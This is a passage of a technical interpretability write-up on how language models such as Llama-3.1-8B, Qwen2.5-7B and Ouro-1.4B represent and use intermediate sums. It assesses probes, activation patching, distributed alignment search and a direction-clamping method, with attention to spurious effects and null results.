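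The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The neurons in each group write to the directions of the probes for the same period. For example, a neuron that is active at every fifth sum writes to the directions of the period-5 probes. One period-10 neuron responds the same way to seven hours after 06:00 and seven months after June. Zeroing only the two neurons that handle parity moved probability from the correct month to the months next to it.

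On hour questions, 17 of the 28 neurons read mainly one operand through **g** and mainly the other through **u**. In one neuron, the **g** reading is high when the hour is a multiple of five, and the **u** reading is high when the offset is one more than a multiple of five. If the two readings were simple cosines, their product would be an equal mixture of the cosine of the operands' sum and the cosine of their difference.

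Averaging such a neuron's activity over all prompts with the same sum would largely cancel the difference and leave a regular pattern in the sum. The paper's plots show such averages, so they would look regular even for a neuron that did nothing but mix.

The sum has to come from a group of neurons with the same period. If these neurons write along suitable directions, their contributions to the difference cancel and their contributions to the sum add up. Feucht and colleagues illustrate this with "four hours after 18:00". They draw each neuron's output as an arrow on its circle, and the arrows for the periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 add up to point towards the position of 22. It would be useful to know how much of the groups' combined output still follows the difference across all prompts.

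### Could the search have found any algorithm?

A more general objection applies to every method that fits a map between a model and a hypothesis. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be any invertible function of the state, some such map can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumption is that different inputs produce different states, which the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues supports for language models.

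A flexible enough map could do the addition itself, just as a probe can. For the August question, it could identify the prompt from the model's state, compute 6 + 8, and put the 14 in a separate coordinate. After the researcher changed that coordinate, the inverse map could return whatever state leads to the desired answer.

Sutter and colleagues also demonstrated the problem in practice, using a task in which the model has to work out which of two people a sentence should name at the end. With non-linear maps, they reached 100% interchange accuracy in language models with random, untrained weights. Those models can't do the task, so the map must have supplied the algorithm.

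Distributed alignment search avoids this result because its map can only rotate the state, and Sutter and colleagues confirm that the problem does not arise for linear maps. For sums, however, a linear map is still too flexible in one respect. Suppose the state holds only copies of the operands, *n***u** + *m***v**, with **u** and **v** perpendicular and of length one. The search can choose the single direction halfway between **u** and **v**, which carries *n* + *m*. Patching that direction from "six months after August" into "three months after January" raises both operands by five:

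$$3\,\mathbf{u}+1\,\mathbf{v}\ \longrightarrow\ 8\,\mathbf{u}+6\,\mathbf{v}$$

The model then has the state it would have for "eight months after June", so it answers February if it adds correctly. The patch has the same effect as swapping a running sum, even though the state never contained one.

Rotation alone therefore doesn't rule out operand copies. The evidence against copies comes from the other findings, that the operands can no longer be exchanged separately from layer 18 on and that copies cannot supply the sum's position on circles of short period.

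Transfer between tasks is a better answer to the objection than the limit to linear maps. A search trained on month questions could predict months by exploiting some accident of those questions, but nothing in that training would lead it to a code that later layers turn into 14 after "21+32=". The transfer doesn't depend on any assumption about how models store information.

A linear patch can also mislead by activating a dormant pathway that the model doesn't otherwise use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that patching a few directions can change the output in this way, as if a feature had changed. This is less likely here because the 28 neurons write into the patched directions during ordinary questions, and the model gets many more answers wrong without them. The steering experiment is more open to this problem because it used tenfold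 strength.

### Other models and other wordings

These results come from a single model, and Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that others work the same way. One of their arguments against rotation is that all 26 of Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes with month offsets up to 12 occur when the answer wraps past December. If the model were rotating around a circle, the step from December to January would be like any other.

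The models that Engels and colleagues tested don't show this pattern. Llama 3 8B, the previous version of the model, got only one of 144 month questions wrong over the same range of offsets. Mistral 7B got 60 of 66 right without a wrap-around and 65 of 78 with one. The comparison isn't exact, because Engels and colleagues worded the questions differently and compared only the probabilities of the twelve months. Still, difficulty with wrapping seems to depend at least partly on the model and the wording, so it is weak evidence of the method a model uses.

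Mistral's mistakes are also inconclusive. Of its 19 wrong months, 17 were one month too early, which could come from rotating slightly too little around a circle or from computing a sum that is one too small. Patching activations from Mistral's month questions into plain additions would show whether it also represents 3 and 15 differently.

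## Does a readable sum affect the model's answer?

Feucht and colleagues changed Llama-3.1-8B's calendar answers by patching, so the sums they found affect what the model writes. Many other reports of a readable sum rely only on a probe, which can't show whether the model uses the sum. Testing that requires changing the sum and checking whether the answer changes to match. The change must leave any copies of the operands intact, since altering those would change the answer too.

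### Replacing a sum but not its operands

Shalev Merin tests whether the model uses a candidate number with a method he calls a clamp. Like distributed alignment search, the clamp replaces the part of the model's state that lies along chosen directions with the same part from a partner problem. Distributed alignment search tunes its directions until the swap has the desired effect on the output. For the clamp, he instead averages the state for each value of the candidate number, using problems other than those under test, and keeps the directions along which these averages differ.

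Averaging the model's states for each running sum doesn't isolate the sum, because the operands also vary with it. Suppose the state at the end of a month question holds only copies of the operands, and the offsets run from 1 to 12. The offset and prompt month each average 7 in questions with a running sum of 14, and 4 in questions with a running sum of 8. The average states therefore differ along the directions that encode the operands, so a clamp meant to change the sum would change the operands instead. The answer would then change just as if the model had used a sum.

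Shalev Merin therefore finds the copied operand's directions in the same way and removes them from the clamp's directions. He shows the effect of this step on the two-step problems of Kudo and colleagues, in a format where Qwen2.5-7B writes the intermediate result and then the answer. He applied the clamp at the end of the question's equation for the intermediate result, several tokens before the model wrote that result. The model wrote the partner's intermediate result in 30% of pairs when the clamp included the copied digit's directions, and in 2% when they were removed. Replacing only the copied digit's directions produced the partner's result in 96% of pairs, as many as replacing the whole state, so nearly all of the 30% must have come from the copy.

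This removal can also delete part of a computed sum, as in Kumar and colleagues' ownership test, which weakens the clamp. Shalev Merin therefore measures how much of the candidate's directions remains after the removal.

He counts a number as used if the clamp changes the output in at least 10 percentage points more of the pairs than a clamp on random directions does, and the confidence interval for that difference is above zero. He counts it as unused if the upper end of the interval is below 2 points, and treats any other result as unclear.

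### Does the clamp work where the answer is known?

Two checks applied the clamp to numbers that Qwen2.5-7B certainly needs. In the first, clamping one token before the model wrote the intermediate result made it write the partner's number in 61% of pairs, while clamping random directions never did. In the second, clamping at the written digit, which the model reads four tokens later to calculate the answer, changed the answer in 81% of pairs. Shalev Merin describes both results as close to guaranteed, because the number is the next token in the first check and the clamped token in the second.

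A harder check needs a value that the model uses but never writes, such as the country in the questions that name a city and ask for its country's capital. Shalev Merin took 1,038 cities in 25 countries, removed the information about the country already present in the tokens of the city's name, and then clamped the 24 directions that separate the countries.

| Part of the state replaced | Partner's capital, at the city's last token | Partner's capital, at the last prompt token |
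|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 85% | 0% |
| The country's directions, copy removed | 79% | 0% |
| The copy's directions | 0% | 0% |
| Random directions | 0% | 0% |

The clamp had a large effect at the city's token, where the model uses the country, and none at the last token, where the country is readable but unused. This shows that the clamp can detect an unwritten value in a pretrained language model. But the country was easy to detect because 99% of its directions survived the removal of the copy, so the test doesn't show that the clamp would detect a fainter value.

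The zero effect at the last token is also weaker evidence than it looks. Replacing the whole state there had no effect, so no part of that state could have had a genuine one. The zero shows only that the clamp didn't create a spurious effect.

Spurious effects are a real risk, as Makelov and colleagues show with a network of three hidden units. Put in terms of sums, suppose a state has the three entries (8, 0, 8). The first holds the sum, but later layers don't read it. The second is zero for every prompt, although later layers would respond to it. They output twice the second entry plus the third, which gives 8. Now patch the direction halfway between the first two entries from a prompt whose sum is 14:

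$$(8,\,0,\,8)\ \longrightarrow\ (11,\,3,\,8),\qquad 2\cdot 3+8=14$$

The patch produces the output a researcher would hope for, but it does so through an entry that is always zero in normal use. Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the part of the direction that later layers can't read and patching again with the rest. Here only the second entry remains, and it is zero in both prompts, so the effect disappears.

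*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares such patches with replacing the whole state at the same place. A patch is suspect if it has a larger effect than replacing the whole. In one of Makelov and colleagues' cases, patching a single direction in an MLP cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the entire MLP raised it by 8%. The comparison doesn't catch every case, because replacing all three entries in the example above also gives 14. For the country, the clamp's 79% was below the 85% for the whole state, and the clamp's directions came from averages rather than a search for an effect on the output.

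The five small transformers trained on modular arithmetic showed most clearly that a value can be present at a token without being used. The operation swap had passed even at their unused filler tokens. At the token where an independent search had located the value, the clamp changed the answer 60 to 98 percentage points more often than random directions did. It had no such effect at the filler tokens.

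### The unwritten sum in Ouro-1.4B

In the word problems with the answer *a* + *b* − *c*, Ouro-1.4B's state contains a faint signal for *a* + *b* just before the model writes the last digit. This signal depends on the operation, but it is unclear whether the model uses it.

Shalev Merin first replaced the sum's signal once, after the third of the model's four loops. The model then wrote the partner's digit in 1.7% of pairs, compared with 90% when he replaced the answer's directions. The answer was already easy to read by then, so it might have overridden any change to the sum. He next clamped the sum's signal at the end of each of the first three loops, before the answer had fully formed. The model then wrote the partner's digit in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions and 91% for the answer's directions.

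Under the rule Shalev Merin had registered in advance, the sum counted as unused, because replacing the directions of *a* − *b* changed the digit even more often than replacing those of the sum. Later tests on the small transformers undermined that rule. Those models were using the value, yet the directions for the wrong operation changed the answer about as often as those for the right one. Compared with random directions alone, Ouro's gain is 3.9 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 5.1. This gain lies between the thresholds, and Shalev Merin calls the sum's use at this position unresolved.

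The 4% could overstate the sum's role, since these clamps predate the step that removes copied operands. It could also understate that role if the clamp was too weak to pick up a signal this faint. To test the second possibility, Shalev Merin added noise to the small transformers' states from which he calculated the clamp's directions, until the value was as faint in them as in Ouro. The clamp still changed the answer in 44% to 98% of pairs, so it would probably have detected the sum if Ouro had relied on it as heavily as the small models did. But the noise affected only the measurement, and the small models still encoded the value strongly. He did not test a model that encodes a value faintly but still uses it.

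Two of the other attempts on Ouro show that an intervention can fail for reasons unrelated to the sum. A single patch after the first loop changed almost nothing, but patching the answer there also had little effect (0.9% of pairs), because the later loops restored it. At the end of the sentence that gives *b*, where the model might hold a running total, replacing the whole state over the closing tokens changed the answer in 0.1% of pairs, while replacing the token of *b* itself changed it in 91%. Ouro evidently takes *b* from the number's own token, so the test can't show whether a running total exists at the end of the sentence.

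### Do models work out intermediate results before writing them?

Kudo and colleagues, in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?", where B is the intermediate result. The model writes a chain of thought that restates each equation before solving it. Besides using the probes described earlier, they patched the model, replacing its states at one equation, four layers at a time, with those from another problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the states at "B=2+3" in the question had almost no effect on the value of B that the model wrote, but replacing them where the chain restated the equation changed it. They conclude that the model computes B while writing the chain.

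This patching result shows only that the written B doesn't depend on the states in the question. The model has just copied the equation into the chain and can calculate from there, so it wouldn't need an earlier value of B even if it had one. When Shalev Merin used the shorter format, in which the chain doesn't restate the equation, replacing the whole state at the end of the question's equation changed the written B in 96% of pairs.

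Direct answers allow a better test, because the model has to get from the question to the answer without writing B. When Kudo and colleagues also tested direct answers, Qwen2.5-7B answered 77.8% of the problems correctly, and their probe read B with 69% accuracy before the answer. In Shalev Merin's version, the model solved 69% of similar problems. At the last prompt token, the same kind of probe read B with up to 58% accuracy, against 20% for always guessing the most common value. But replacing the entire state at this token left the answers unchanged, so the model didn't use whatever the probe was reading there.

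Clamps at two other positions gave mixed results. The figures are the shares of pairs in which the model gave the partner's answer.

| Part of the state replaced | End of B's equation | Just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 86% | 85% |
| Copied digit's directions | 83% | 24% |
| Answer's directions | – | 46% |
| B's directions, nothing removed | 28% | 35% |
| B's directions, copy and answer removed | 1% | 3% |

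The low figure in the last row is very weak evidence that the model doesn't use B, because removing both the copy and the answer left only 35% to 54% of B's directions. In the small transformers, a clamp that kept 26% to 44% of a value's directions detected the value in only three of five models. In one of the other two, the result counted as "unused", although the same clamp without the removal changed the answer in 97% of pairs.

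Shalev Merin then turned to whole-state replacement, which needs no choice of directions. He paired problems that have the same answer but different values of B, as in this example:

- "A=1+B, B=3+2", where B is 5 and the answer is 6
- "A=2+B, B=3+1", where B is 4 and the answer is also 6

If the model carried B forward as a separate number, moving it from the second problem into the first would give 1 + 4 = 5, which is neither problem's answer. Five tokens lie between B's equation and the token just before the answer: the semicolon, the letter and question mark of "A?", and the letter and equals sign of the line the model completes. He replaced the states at all five tokens after every layer. The model gave the predicted answer in 0.3% of pairs that differed in the equation's first digit and 0.2% of pairs that differed in its second. Replacing the differing digit's own token produced the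 predicted answer in 90% and 88% of those pairs, respectively.

This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-7B doesn't carry B on its own past its equation in these problems. But pairs with equal answers can't show whether the model has already worked out the answer, because the replacement would bring in the same answer. In another set of pairs, the number added to B was the same but the answers differed, so a carried operand, a carried B or a finished answer would each produce the partner's answer. The model gave the partner's answer in 8.1% and 8.3% of pairs, compared with more than 99% for the operand's own token. This result is unresolved because Shalev Merin had required at least 10% to conclude that the model carries something and an upper bound below 2% to conclude that it doesn't.

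He later replaced the five positions one at a time and found that most of the 8% came from the equals sign, which gave 5.8% and 5.4% when replaced alone. The other four together gave 1.1% and 2.0%. The equals sign can't be passing on B as a separate number, because the pairs with equal answers would have revealed it. It may hold a partly formed answer, or it may hold B or B's operands in a form tied to the number added to B. If the equals sign counts as part of the model's output, as in Kudo and colleagues' format, the result fits their view that the model hasn't derived the answer by the end of the question. Under Shalev Merin's registered reading, the equals sign comes before the answer.

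His results for direct answers are therefore consistent with Kudo and colleagues' conclusion about the intermediate result, though only for single-digit problems that one model answers correctly. They don't establish that B is ever a separate step. The operands' tokens keep affecting the answer until about layer 23 of 28, which would also fit a model that looks up a memorised answer for the three digits. For problems with a written chain, his tests can't show whether the model already holds B before the chain begins.

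### A readable carry that didn't steer the answer

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (November 2026), Niall Dalton reports a failed attempt to control the carries in a model's additions. He studied sums of up to six digits in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developers have released checkpoints from successive training stages. Linear probes could read the carries at nearly every layer, about equally well in the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning and in the final model. Pushing the model's state along the probes' directions did not change the carries as intended.

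He then tried two other interventions on matched pairs of problems with opposite incoming carries in one column. He chose the problems so that flipping the carry should change only one digit of the answer. If the column contains 3 + 4, for example, its digit should change from 7 to 8 without affecting the next column. He counted a changed answer as a success only if every digit matched the prediction.

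| Intervention | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search, 64 test pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |

The second intervention, which patched layer 27 at the eight tokens before the column's calculation, never produced the predicted answer in another 64 pairs. The alignment search, trained on 1,024 pairs, succeeded in 8 of 64 (12.5%) and often disturbed the other digits. Given sampling error, its true success rate could be between about 6% and 23%, which is too low for reliable control but doesn't rule out some effect.

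The steering may have failed because the probes read the operands. Copies of the digits in the next column are usually enough to predict a carry. Pushing the state along such a probe's direction would alter those copies, and so change more of the answer than a carry should.

A probe's weights can also be a poor direction for steering even when the model has computed the carry. Suppose one entry of the state holds the carry plus some other quantity, and a second entry holds that quantity alone. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first. Pushing the state along the probe's weights raises the first entry and lowers the second, which also changes the other quantity. Changing only the carry would mean changing only the first entry.

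The patching may have failed simply because the model had written the carry down. Dalton patched the model while it was reasoning step by step, and in another experiment he blocked its attention to parts of that reasoning. Blocking the passage that applied a carry did little more damage than blocking a random passage. Also blocking the passage before it, where the model had worked out the carry, disrupted the final model significantly more than blocking a random pair. Patching eight tokens at one layer, like blocking only one passage, could have left another written copy for the model to use.

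Dalton suggests that the model may spread carries over many positions or encode them non-linearly, and he doesn't conclude that it ignores them. His results could also mean that he chose a poor place to look, that the search didn't train well, or that he was wrong to assume the model works with carries at all. He adds that the same methods might succeed in other settings.

### When an intervention changes nothing

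If replacing the whole state at one position and layer doesn't change the answer, the later computation doesn't need anything specific to that state. The model may still have used the value. In the questions about capitals, replacing the state at the city's token worked well in early layers, but it switched the answer in only 58% of prompts at layer 20 and in none at layer 24. A researcher who tried only layer 24 would have missed that the model used the country, because by then the model had already moved that information elsewhere.

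A value may also be stored in several places, so the model can still produce its usual answer when only one copy is replaced. Shalev Merin therefore replaced all five positions at once, after every layer. A null result from clamping only a few directions is even weaker evidence, because the value may lie partly outside them. Such a result needs a comparison in which the same kind of clamp detects a value the model is known to use. The two cases should have a similar signal strength, distance from the answer, and share of the directions left after removing the copies.

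In month questions, different sums can give the same answer. "Six months after August" has a running sum of 14 and "sixteen months after October" has a running sum of 26, but the answer to both is February. Swapping one sum for the other would leave the answer unchanged, even if the swap worked perfectly and the model relied completely on the sum. About one in twelve pairs chosen at random from the full grid has this problem, and a researcher should exclude those pairs before counting how often the answer changes.
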